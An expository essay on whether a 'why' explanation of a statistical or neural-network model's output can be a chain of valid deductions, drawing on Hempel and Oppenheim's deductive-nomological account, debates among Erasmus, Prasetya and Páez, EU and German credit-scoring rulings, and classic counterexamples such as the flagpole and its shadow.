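# Can a "why" explanation of a statistical model be a chain of valid deductions?

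## What would it mean for a "why" to be answered by deduction?

A deductive explanation answers a why-question by showing that the thing asked about follows, by logic alone, from stated facts and rules. An early form of the idea is Aristotle's model of proof, which Corcoran describes in *Aristotle's Demonstrative Logic* as a chain of deductively evident steps from premises known to be true. In the twentieth century, philosophers of science developed the idea into an exact account of scientific explanation. It now matters in practice because programs fitted to past data help decide who gets a mortgage and estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the people affected ask why. It is far from obvious whether such a program allows a deductive answer.

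Researchers who try to explain these programs also treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller adopts that definition in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and adds that why-questions are more complicated than they look because they involve a contrast, as in "why this rather than that?"

The logician Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, starts from a clerk who turns down a loan. The clerk owes the customer an explanation, he argues. The customer wants to know the rules and to be sure that they are the same for everyone, she may be able to improve her application once she knows them, and she deserves treatment as a rational being. Between two people an informal sense of "explanation" will do. Once the bank hands the decision to a computer, somebody has to define what the computer must produce, and Dowek's first candidate is a proof. His loan case fits in three lines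 (a guarantor is a person who promises to pay if the borrower does not):

1. The bank refuses every application without a guarantor.
2. This application has no guarantor.
3. So the bank refuses this application.

The step to line 3 is valid, which means that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. The reverse inference, from "the bank refused this application" to "the application had no guarantor", is not valid, since the bank may refuse applications on other grounds too. A valid argument can still have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound deduction must also have true premises.

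An explanation can be sound even if the rule it cites is unfair. Dowek points out that if the bank refused people because of their eye colour, citing that rule would explain a refusal just as well, and the customer would at least know what to object to.

A derivation is a sequence of such steps. The Logic Notes' *Derivation Glossary* defines it as a finite list of formulae that ends in the conclusion, where each formula is either a premise or an immediate consequence of earlier ones. The three lines about the bank form a very short derivation. The same definition applies to a real case, which may take thousands of lines.

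With these terms the ideal comes down to four requirements:

1. The explainer states every premise, including those that seem too obvious to mention.
2. Every step is valid.
3. The series of steps comes to an end.
4. The last statement is the very thing that the question was about.

Everyday explanations often leave out a premise. "We refused you because you have no guarantor" omits the bank's rule, and the refusal doesn't follow without it. Explanations can also establish something other than what was asked. If a customer asks why her own application failed, a sound argument that applications like hers usually fail doesn't answer her question.

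### Where the whys stop

The requirement that the chain of deductions end looks like the hardest to meet. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods for interpreting machine learning, remarks that one has answered a why-question when one can no longer keep asking why. Taken literally, this standard would rule out nearly every explanation. The philosopher Lipton observes in *What Good Is an Explanation?* that we can almost always sensibly ask why the explanation itself is so. If the remark instead describes when people actually stop asking, then the quality of an explanation depends on the listener's patience.

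Lipton has a better answer to the regress of whys, which is that an explanation can give us understanding without itself being explained. The same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon takes as long to spin once on its axis as to orbit the earth. Why the two periods match is a good further question, but someone who can't answer it still understands why we only ever see one side. Aristotle reached a similar view about proof in *Posterior Analytics*. He argued that the regress has to stop at premises that nobody demonstrates, so not all knowledge can come from demonstration.

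On this reading, a derivation is finished when every line is either a stated premise or a valid consequence of earlier lines, whether or not the questioner is satisfied. Asking why a premise holds (for example, why the bank insists on guarantors) requires a new derivation with a new conclusion.

That settles the regress, but nothing so far prevents an explainer from taking "the bank refuses this application" as a premise and stopping there. The resulting one-line derivation explains nothing, even though its premise is true, it contains no invalid step and its conclusion is right.

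### The deductive-nomological account

The classic statement of the ideal, in Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), closes that hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern discussion of scientific explanation really begins with their model.

Their first example is a thermometer. Someone plunges it into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it climbs. The heat reaches the glass tube first; the glass expands, the space inside grows, and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass does, and the column rises. Hempel and Oppenheim sort the statements in this account into two groups. Antecedent conditions are particular facts, for instance that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in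 hot water. General laws are statements such as those on how mercury and glass expand with heat. Together the two groups entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise. In a schema:

- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (antecedent conditions)
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
- therefore E (the sentence that describes what happened)

The C and L sentences make up the explanans, the part that explains, and E is the explanandum, the part to be explained. On this account, asking why E happened means asking under what laws and because of what conditions it happened.

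Hempel and Oppenheim put four conditions on the schema. E must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle (they note that this already follows from the demand that it entail an empirical fact). Every sentence in the explanans must also be true. An explanation of this kind, now called deductive-nomological, or D-N (from the Greek *nomos*, law), is a sound deduction of E from particular facts and at least one law that the deduction needs.

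The requirement that the deduction need the law rules out trivial explanations. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) illustrates this with something the philosopher John Dewey noticed while washing dishes. Soap bubbles swelled out from under hot upturned tumblers and then shrank back. We can validly deduce "the bubbles first expanded" from "the bubbles first expanded and then receded". The premise is true, but the deduction uses no law, so it does not count as an explanation.

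Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true, after considering whether strong support from the evidence would be enough. Under the weaker rule, an account could be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next, when new findings came in. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct, however reasonable it was to believe it. The four requirements of the bare ideal are more lenient about truth, since the argument about golden toasters meets all of them.

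What counts as a law is less clear. Hempel counts "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" as a law, but not "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Even if the second statement is true, it gives no reason to think that a new member would also have been bald. Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition of a law, and philosophers still disagree about whether the local generalisations of biology and economics, which have many exceptions, qualify. The bank's rule does fairly well on the school-board test, because the bank would also have refused another applicant who came without a guarantor. But the rule is not a law of nature, and the bank can repeal it at any time. Dowek treats such a rule as an axiom, which seems reasonable while the rule is in force.

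Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. The deduction is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after E has happened, and a prediction if they supply them beforehand. So an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises, known in time, would have allowed someone to predict E. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" fails this test, since many cars don't overturn when a tyre blows out.

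Later critics produced derivations that satisfy the D-N conditions and still seem to explain nothing. Hempel added another account, inductive-statistical explanation, for laws that give only probabilities. In this account, the law makes the event highly probable without entailing it.

### A model fitted to data

The guarantor rule exists because somebody at the bank decided on it, but the rule inside a statistical model comes about differently. A statistical model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a score or a verdict. People choose the function's general form, which has gaps called parameters to be filled with numbers.

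Training sets the values of the parameters. The lender gathers past loans whose outcomes it knows. A training program starts with initial parameter values, computes the model's outputs for the past loans, measures how far they are from the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the values to reduce the total error. It repeats this until further adjustments barely reduce the error. The lender then freezes the parameters and applies the function to new applicants. The number of parameters varies enormously between models. ResNet, an image classifier that Gilpin and colleagues use as an example, has about 50 million.

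A model with four parameters is enough to show most of the difficulties. Suppose a lender's fitted model uses three yes/no features, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant of −2.5, and approves the application if the total is above 0. One applicant has a guarantor and a permanent job but not a long credit history.

| Feature | Weight | This applicant |
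| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantor | 2 | yes |
| Permanent job | 2 | yes |
| Long credit history | 1 | no |

The model approves her application, and she asks why.

One common kind of reply is a feature relevance score for each input, a number that represents the input's share in the output. The methods LIME and SHAP compute such scores. She would receive three numbers, one each for her guarantor, her job and her credit history.

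### The model and the world

Her question could be about what the model returns or about whether she will repay the loan, and the two are easy to confuse. The weights, the constant and her three answers determine that the model returns "approve" for her, and this remains true whatever happens to the loan afterwards. Whether she will repay depends on her employer, her health and many other things that are not in the table.

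Dowek makes the same distinction with a weather forecast. A program computes that the temperature in Tokyo tomorrow will be 19°C. He is willing to call this computation a proof about a "fictive" world, the one that the axioms of the numerical model define. Only a comparison of past forecasts with measured temperatures can support the separate claim that this world is close enough to the real Tokyo, and new measurements may always overturn that claim.

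Hempel separates two uses of "why." An explanation-seeking question takes a statement to be true and asks how the fact came about. A reason-seeking question asks what grounds there are for believing the statement, as when someone hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and asks why that should be so. "Why did the model approve her?" is naturally an explanation-seeking question, since the approval has already happened. A loan officer who asks "Why will she repay?" on the day of the application wants grounds for believing she will, since nobody knows yet. If she does repay, someone may ask years later how she managed it, and the answer will presumably mention her salary rather than the weights in the lender's model.

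A derivation from the weights therefore cannot establish whether the applicant will repay, which is what the loan officer wants to know. None of its premises is about repayment. To conclude that the applicant will repay, the lender would have to add a premise about borrowers, such as "everyone the model approves repays", and a single default by an approved borrower would make that premise false.

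## Is the model's own calculation already such a chain?

For the lender's four-parameter model, it is. Write *g*, *j* and *h* for the guarantor, the permanent job and the long credit history. The calculation behind the applicant's approval then looks like this:

1. For any applicant, the model returns "approve" if 2*g* + 2*j* + 1*h* − 2.5 is above 0, and "refuse" otherwise.
2. For this applicant, *g* = 1, *j* = 1 and *h* = 0.
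3. 2 × 1 = 2 (guarantor)
4. 2 × 1 = 2 (permanent job)
5. 1 × 0 = 0 (credit history)
6. 2 + 2 = 4
7. 4 + 0 = 4
8. 4 − 2.5 = 1.5
9. 1.5 is above 0.
10. So the model returns "approve" for this applicant.

Lines 1 and 2 are premises, lines 3 to 9 are arithmetic, and line 10 follows from the rest. The derivation states every premise, every step is valid, and it ends after ten lines with the approval she asked about. It doesn't assume the approval, because nothing about approval follows without the general rule in line 1. The computer's calculation is a series of electrical events, while the derivation is a list of statements about them. But the two match step by step, so logging the operations produces the derivation.

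A neural network does the same kind of arithmetic many times over. It consists of units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and then applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is max(0, *z*), which leaves a positive total *z* as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. A group of units that work side by side forms a layer. Suppose the lender switches to a small network whose first layer has two units:

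- *a*₁ = max(0, *g* + *j* − 1)
- *a*₂ = max(0, *h* − *g*)

For our applicant, the total in the first unit is 1, so *a*₁ = 1. The total in the second is −1, so *a*₂ = 0. The next layer does the same kind of calculation on these two numbers as the first layer did on her three answers. In general, a layer with input list *x*, a table of weights *W* and a list of constants *b* returns max(0, *Wx* + *b*). Replacing negative totals with 0 is the only step that isn't plain arithmetic, and it is also a valid argument. The unit returns 0 whenever the total is negative, and this total is negative, so the unit returns 0.

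### What has to go into the premises

The loan example needs only two premises and school arithmetic because its numbers don't have to be rounded. On a real computer, the derivation must also account for rounding and the order of the additions. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A lender with a cut-off at 100.5 would refuse the applicant in one case and approve her in the other.

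Real machines keep more digits, and the effect is usually tiny. But chips that add many numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order. So a derivation of the machine's actual output has to state the rounding rule and the order of operations, as well as the weights and the input.

Some models also involve chance. A program that writes text typically computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. Most computers make such draws with a fixed procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. If the premises include the seed and the procedure, the draws follow deductively too. If nobody recorded the seed, the weights and the input entail only how probable each word was, so there is no deductive explanation of why the program produced this word rather than another.

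### Why the calculation ends

In a feedforward network, numbers pass from each layer to the next and never go back. The network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of units in each, so its calculation always finishes, and an engineer can count the operations before running it. Recurrent networks feed some of their outputs back in. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) point out that one can always unroll such a network by writing out each pass through the loop as if it were another layer. This gives a finite derivation as long as the number of passes is finite.

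That condition matters for models that generate text. Such a model produces one token, a word or a piece of a word, each time it runs. The surrounding program appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The weights don't normally guarantee that the marker ever comes, and a model can get stuck repeating a phrase, so developers set a maximum number of tokens in the surrounding program. Since each pass is a finite calculation, the derivation of a whole answer can't be longer than that maximum times the length of the longest pass. The token limit guarantees that the chain ends, so it belongs among the premises too.

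### A network that grades mammograms

A derivation isn't necessarily an explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues call it one for networks of any size. Their example is a system that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer. The system sorts mammograms into four grades (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense). The researchers trained it on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977, where it agreed with the expert's grade 77% of the time.

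The network is a ResNet-18, from the same family as the 50-million-parameter classifier in the survey by Gilpin and colleagues, but smaller. The first 17 of its 18 layers are convolutional, meaning that each unit works on a small patch of the image and the layer uses the same weights for every patch. The last layer combines the results into a score for each grade.

Erasmus and colleagues explain a single output using the D-N pattern. The premises are the network's architecture, its weights and connections, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The conclusion is that the network classified image *I* as *c*. They also list "the output value *c*" as a premise. This looks like a slip, since assuming the classification would make the derivation circular, and the other premises entail it anyway.

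For ResNet-18, this derivation would have about 3.6 billion lines per image. The standard version of the network has about 11.7 million parameters and sorts images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories. Each number in one early layer is a weighted sum of 576 others, and that layer alone produces about 200,000 such numbers. The whole network performs roughly 1.8 billion multiplications per image and adds each product to a running total. The derivation has one line for each multiplication and one for each addition. Someone who checked a line every second, day and night, would need more than a century.

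Erasmus and colleagues argue that this length makes the derivation hard to follow but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. They defend the "indefeasibility thesis", which says that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. For D-N explanations, they argue that if *x* follows from a law *L* and some observations *E*, then *x* also follows from *E* and a longer list of laws *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ that together entail *L*. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table when someone brings a magnet near it. We can explain this with the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, or with a much longer account that includes friction, the distance of the magnet and the laws of motion. The longer account is harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws.

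They also argue for the thesis on three other accounts of explanation, including Hempel's inductive-statistical one. The case is less straightforward on Hempel's account because further facts can raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, whereas no additional premise can make a valid deduction invalid.

The thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is easier to accept because it allows that a more complex explanation may be a worse one. In their view, complexity damages understanding. They draw on recent work in philosophy, which holds that to understand a phenomenon, a person must both have an explanation of it and meet some further condition, such as grasping that explanation. An engineer may grasp an explanation that a radiologist can't. So the 3.6 billion lines may explain a patient's grade even if she doesn't understand them. Similarly, teachers often explain things that their students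 don't understand yet. Researchers commonly speak of a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability, but on this view the trade-off is between accuracy and understandability.

To remedy this, Erasmus and colleagues propose interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Sometimes this only requires a simpler deduction from the same premises, as one might want for a mathematical proof that leaves steps to a computer. Whether shorter deductions exist for networks is a separate question.

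### Too many premises to explain?

Some philosophers build simplicity into the definition of explanation. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (ANNs are artificial neural networks), grants the thesis for the D-N account but shows that it fails on Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. Kitcher held that science explains by deriving many different facts from the same few patterns of argument. For example, physicists put masses, positions and velocities into Newton's few laws to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. On this account, a set of patterns explains more if it covers more kinds of facts, needs fewer kinds of premises, and puts tighter limits on what may fill the blanks in each pattern.

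Prasetya finds that the mammogram network does well on only one unificationist criterion, tight limits on what may fill an argument's blanks, because only pixel values may fill its blanks. The network covers one narrow kind of fact, the grading of breast images, and each of its weights is a premise that nobody can derive from anything simpler. Joining all the weights into one premise with "and" would not help, he adds, since one could do that with any list. He concludes that networks are explainable in the D-N sense but not in the unificationist sense, and that we should ask in what sense they are explainable rather than whether they are.

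Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, agree with him about which question to ask but disagree with his answer. They note that Kitcher's explanations are themselves deductions, and that a deduction in a less unified set is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. They add that unification is a virtue of whole theories, and that AI research has a good deal of it. For example, researchers train very different networks by the same kind of gradual adjustment, called gradient descent, and use the ResNet-18 design for many kinds of images.

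A strict follower of Kitcher could challenge the first of these replies. Kitcher used unification to decide which valid deductions count as explanations, so a follower could deny that a deduction outside the best set is an explanation. The appeal to AI research seems to miss the patient's question. Gradient descent may explain how the network got its weights, but she wants to know why her image received this grade.

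Erasmus and Brunet could also appeal to Kitcher, who wanted science to reduce the number of *types* of facts we must accept without explanation. The derivation for the mammogram has billions of lines but only a handful of types of step (multiply, add, replace negatives, compare), and "this weight has this value" is arguably one type of fact with 11 million instances. Someone who counts this way can treat all networks as instances of one pattern that covers a wide range of outputs. Prasetya would presumably object that this repeats the trick with "and". The derivation depends almost entirely on the individual numbers, and the common pattern doesn't explain why the network classified the image as dense rather than fatty.

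### Are the premises true, and are they laws?

Unlike Prasetya, Páez challenges the D-N explanation itself in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI). He calls the claim that these networks are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". He argues that it is trivial if an explanation is just whatever states of the machine produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that somebody can give.

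One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the weights. Training can produce many different sets of weights that predict equally well, so he thinks we can't establish which possible model produced the output or describe that model truthfully. This conflates whether the training data determine the weights with whether anyone can know them. The data don't determine the weights, but the lender can read them in the file that its program loads. The objection is much stronger for the customer. If the lender keeps the file secret, she can't check any of the weights, and the derivation she is shown could belong to another model.

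Páez also argues that we can't make sense of the path from inputs to output, even with all the weights in view. In a network with functions like max(0, *z*), the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, which is a large part of why nobody can survey the derivation. But this does not make any step invalid, so Erasmus and colleagues can treat it as a problem of understanding. The two sides also don't disagree about chance, at least as far as the weights are concerned. Páez doubts that there are deterministic laws linking kinds of inputs to outputs, but he accepts that a trained network does not itself behave randomly.

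His complaint about laws goes deeper. Hempel denied the title of law to any statement that merely sums up a finite number of particular facts. For Páez a description of a trained network is just such a sum, a long list of particular weights in a device made for one purpose. A defender has two ways to answer:

- Line 1 of the loan derivation covers every possible applicant, so it does as well on Hempel's school-board test as the guarantor rule did. Without a permanent job, for instance, she would have scored 2 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model would have refused her.
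- The weights could move from the laws to the antecedent conditions, as particular facts about what is in the computer's memory. The general premise would then be that machines of this type carry out their instructions as specified.

Lines 1 to 10 are a valid derivation even though neither premise is a law of nature, because a finite chain of valid deductions doesn't require one. Someone who demands a law will side with Páez, but that dispute is about what may be called a "D-N explanation".

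Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand the system, which he measures by what they can do with it. Someone who understands a model can say what it would have returned for different inputs, and perhaps repair, improve or game it. The ten lines about the loan do very well by this test, but the 3.6 billion lines about the mammogram do badly, because a reader who wants to know what would happen with a slightly different image has to run the whole calculation again.

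Erasmus and colleagues also want explanations that people can understand, so the two sides would probably recommend similar work in the laboratory. They disagree about whether a company has explained a decision if it only gives the customer its formula and every step of the calculation. Erasmus and colleagues hold that it has, even if the customer can't understand them.

### What the EU's highest court requires

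A real dispute of this sort led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people who face such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Contrary to its assessment, the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

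A court in Vienna asked an expert what the bureau had to disclose to her. The expert said it had to disclose, at minimum, her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. These are nearly all the premises needed to derive her score. To let her check it, the expert also wanted the bureau to disclose scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

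The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The bureau must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used, and the complexity of the calculation is no excuse for not doing so. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data.

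The judges were interpreting a regulation that demands clear and plain language, so they didn't decide what an explanation is in general. Still, they described the woman's entitlement as a genuine right to an explanation and made intelligibility part of it, which Erasmus and colleagues would not do. They also required the explanation to be accurate, since the words "actually applied" rule out a simple account of a calculation that never took place. The Court said specifically that the bureau must explain the gap between the good score it had reported to her and the profile that led to the refusal.

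The ruling also leaves room for a simple formula, so the ten lines about the loan would have a fair chance of being accepted. At least one company has moved toward a simpler formula. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* describes a new score that SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced in March 2026. The new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 250, and consumers can recalculate their points themselves.

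Courts are still working out how much of the calculation a bureau must reveal. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the material to an authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a blanket trade secrecy claim from SCHUFA. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, and a court in Dresden must rehear four cases. In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned an order for a bureau to hand over the general economic statistics it feeds into its formula. The court held that these statistics are not in themselves personal data, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. A customer may therefore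 learn how the bureau used her own data but still lack some of the premises she would need to derive her score.

### A conclusion about the network

As with the loan, even a sound derivation of the mammogram's grade shows only what the network returned, not that the tissue is dense.

To explain why the network's grades are usually right, Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's inductive-statistical account. They treat details of the training process as statistical laws and the nature of the training data as particular facts, which together are supposed to make accurate outputs probable. Páez replies that they don't say how details of training could amount to a law. He also objects that they change what is being explained, from the single events Hempel's account was meant for to an overall rate of accuracy.

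Proving that the network returned a grade doesn't prove that the grade is correct. The network and the expert agreed on 77% of 8,977 mammograms, so they gave different grades to about 2,000. For each of those, at least one of the two grades was wrong, and sometimes it was presumably the network's. Even then, there is a sound derivation, billions of lines long, showing that the network returned that grade.

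## Does a valid derivation explain its conclusion?

Erasmus and colleagues count the billions of lines behind a mammogram's grade as an explanation because they fit the D-N pattern. But some much shorter derivations also fit that pattern and explain nothing. Critics of Hempel and Oppenheim collected several, mostly in the 1960s, which are useful because each lacks something specific that a good explanation has.

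### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground while the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the height of the pole equals the length of its shadow times the tangent of the sun's angle. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the shadow is 10 metres long. This derivation explains the shadow's length well. But we can also use the same law to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. That deduction is just as sound and needs the law just as much, yet hardly anyone would accept it as explaining why the pole is 10 metres high.

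In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of this debate, the philosopher Wesley Salmon credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger. Salmon says the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. He lists other deductions that don't explain their conclusions. We can deduce a storm from a sharp drop in a barometer's reading, although the state of the atmosphere causes both. We can deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon some time *after* it. Sailors long before Newton could have derived the tides from the position and phase of the moon, but they couldn't explain them.

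These derivations lack the right direction of dependence. Their premises entail the conclusion without stating what the conclusion depends on.

Hempel knew about the problem but was not convinced by it. His own example was a pendulum 100 centimetres long, which takes two seconds to complete a full swing. The law *t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of free fall, lets us deduce the period *t* from the length *l*, or the length from the period. People readily accept that the length explains the period, but not the reverse. One possible reason is that we can change the length at will, and the period then follows. Hempel answered that we can change the period at will too, by changing the length. He concluded that common sense gives no clear ground for choosing between the two deductions.

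His answer seems to concede the point, since we change the period *by* changing the length and never the other way round. Bromberger's treatment of the same example suggests another reason, which is that a motionless pendulum has a length but no period, so the length can hardly depend on the period.

Kitcher tried to get the direction of explanation from unification, without assuming anything about causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he argued that we already derive the dimensions of poles, mountains and organisms from their origins and later history. A second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would add no new conclusions. If it replaced the existing pattern, we would lose many conclusions, because many objects cast no usable shadow. This argument doesn't work everywhere. In Newton's mechanics, the same laws let us derive the planets' present motions from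 their future positions as easily as we derive the future from the present. The two sets of derivations look equally unified, but we ordinarily accept only the forward ones as explanations.

Backward derivations are easy to construct for statistical models too. Suppose an auditor knows the lender's four parameters and that our applicant scored 1.5, has a guarantor and doesn't have a long credit history. Then 2 + 2*j* + 0 − 2.5 = 1.5, so *j* = 1, which means she has a permanent job. The deduction is sound, but her credit score is not the reason she has a permanent job.

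### Birth-control pills and hexed salt

Salmon's best-known example runs as follows:

1. All males who take birth-control pills regularly fail to get pregnant.
2. John Jones is a male who takes birth-control pills regularly.
3. So John Jones fails to get pregnant.

The argument is sound, and its general premise supports claims about what would happen to other men. In a similar example, someone touches table salt with a witch's wand to hex it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this sample is hexed salt, so it dissolves. The premises about the pills and the hex are true, but neither the pills nor the hex affects the outcome.

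This time, relevance is missing. Salmon called irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", and he judged relevance by probability. The pills change the chance of pregnancy among women, but among men the chance is zero with or without them, so for men the pills are irrelevant. Hempel's rule that the deduction must need its law doesn't exclude such irrelevancies. The conclusion doesn't follow without "all hexed salt dissolves", so the deduction needs that premise, though not the word "hexed". Logic alone can't exclude the word, because a valid argument stays valid when we add a true but irrelevant condition.

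### Explaining an ink stain without a law

Michael Scriven denied that a valid derivation is even necessary for an explanation. In his example, you reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the table, and an ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. When someone asks how the carpet was damaged, you answer that you knocked over the ink. Scriven held that this explanation is complete and that a caveman could give it with as much certainty as a physicist. Nobody could state a true universal law that covers the case without cheating with phrases like "knock hard enough". In his view, a law may help justify such an explanation if somebody challenges it, but it is not part of the explanation.

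Hempel replied that anyone who gives this answer tacitly claims that some law holds. "The table was knocked, then the bottle tipped over, then ink dripped on the rug" only describes a sequence of events. To say that the rug was stained *because* of the knock is to say that knocks of this kind generally have effects of this kind. He also doubted the caveman's certainty. The caveman might well assume that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth, and so wrongly expect mercury to leave a stain. If his explanation depends on that assumption, it is false. Hempel agreed that no known law yields the exact size and shape of the stain, but he argued that "I knocked over the ink" doesn't explain them either.

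Hempel compared such answers to mathematicians' proofs, which usually leave out steps that the reader can supply. The comparison seems too generous to the explanation of the ink stain. A mathematician can normally fill in the missing steps on request, but the person who spilled the ink may be sure that *some* law connects the knock with the stain without being able to state it. So Hempel makes a good case that "because" carries a general claim, but he doesn't show that people who explain things have a derivation. Many good everyday explanations don't meet the ideal's first requirement, that the explainer state every premise. With a statistical model, the explainer has less of an excuse for leaving premises out, because the general rule that connects the input with the output is stored in a file.

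### Why this and not that

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen held that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that a why-question always asks why one thing is the case rather than certain alternatives. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "why this one and not that one?" or "why is it warped now, when it was straight before?" The alternatives the questioner has in mind depend on the context, as does the kind of answer that would be relevant, such as a cause or a function. A good answer, he thought, makes the actual outcome more probable relative to the alternatives.

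In an example from Bromberger, someone asks why a certain live oak keeps its leaves in winter and is told that all live oaks do. Bromberger regards this reply as a rejection of the question rather than an answer to it, because the question suggests that the tree is unusual. If the question is instead why the oak keeps its leaves when the maple next to it is bare, "it's a live oak" is at least the start of an answer.

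The loan applicant's question also depends on whom she is compared with. Suppose the model refused two of her neighbours, one with only a guarantor and one with only a permanent job, who each scored 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The model approved her rather than the first neighbour because she has a permanent job, and rather than the second because she has a guarantor. The ten-line derivation contains the material for both answers, but nothing in it determines which one to give.

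Van Fraassen also wanted context to account for the direction of explanations. He suggested that a shadow's length can explain a tower's height if the builder chose the height to cast a shadow of that length. Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for such a shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. This seems right, and it is compatible with the tower's height explaining the shadow's length, as it ordinarily does.

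They also complained more generally that if context alone decides what is relevant, an astrologer may explain the time of someone's death by the position of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science doesn't recognise that kind of relevance, but then current science, much more than his theory, determines what counts as an explanation. A trained model allows a more definite check. A feature is relevant to the contrast between "approve" and "refuse" if changing it, perhaps together with others, can change the verdict, and anyone with access to the model can test this.

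### Proofs that explain nothing

Mathematicians have long distinguished proofs that merely establish a theorem from proofs that also show why it holds. Dowek builds his definition of explanation on this distinction. He starts with a proof that shows why the perpendicular bisectors of a triangle's three sides meet at one point. The perpendicular bisector of a side contains exactly the points equally far from the two ends of that side. Let *M* be the point where the bisectors of *AB* and *BC* meet. Then *M* is as far from *A* as from *B*, and as far from *B* as from *C*. So it is as far from *A* as from *C*, which puts it on the third bisector as well.

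Dowek then gives four proofs that explain nothing:

- **The four-colour theorem.** Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Appel, Haken and Koch reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 and checked one by one that each has a certain property. Dowek thinks this calls for an explanation more than it gives one. If we drew 1,482 triangles and found that the bisectors met in every one, we would want to know why.
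- **The weather forecast.** The computation that yields 19°C for Tokyo is a proof within its model, but it is so long that nobody can combine its steps into a reason.
- **Classification by nearby data.** A program compares a new picture with stored pictures of cats and dogs. On average it is closer to the dogs, so the program concludes that it most likely shows a dog. A reason would mention the ears or the muzzle. Here the obstacle is the quantity of data.
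- **An arbitrary multiplication.** School arithmetic proves that 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668, and that's all there is to it.

The multiplication takes a few lines, so length can't be the whole problem. Dowek says it is hard even to imagine what an explanation would look like in this case.

### Why 12345679 × 36 is a row of fours

He contrasts this with another multiplication, 12345679 × 36 = 444444444 (the first number has no 8). Anyone can check it with pencil and paper, but the result looks too regular to be an accident, and the check doesn't show where the regularity comes from.

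The first clue is that 36 = 9 × 4. It turns out that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111, and multiplying both sides by 4 gives the row of fours. But nothing in that last step depends on the 4. For any digit *n* from 1 to 9,

12345679 × 9 × *n* = 111111111 × *n*

and the right-hand side is a row of nine *n*'s. Lewis Carroll used this as a trick at children's parties. He asked a child for her favourite digit, multiplied it by 9 in his head, and had her multiply 12345679 by the result.

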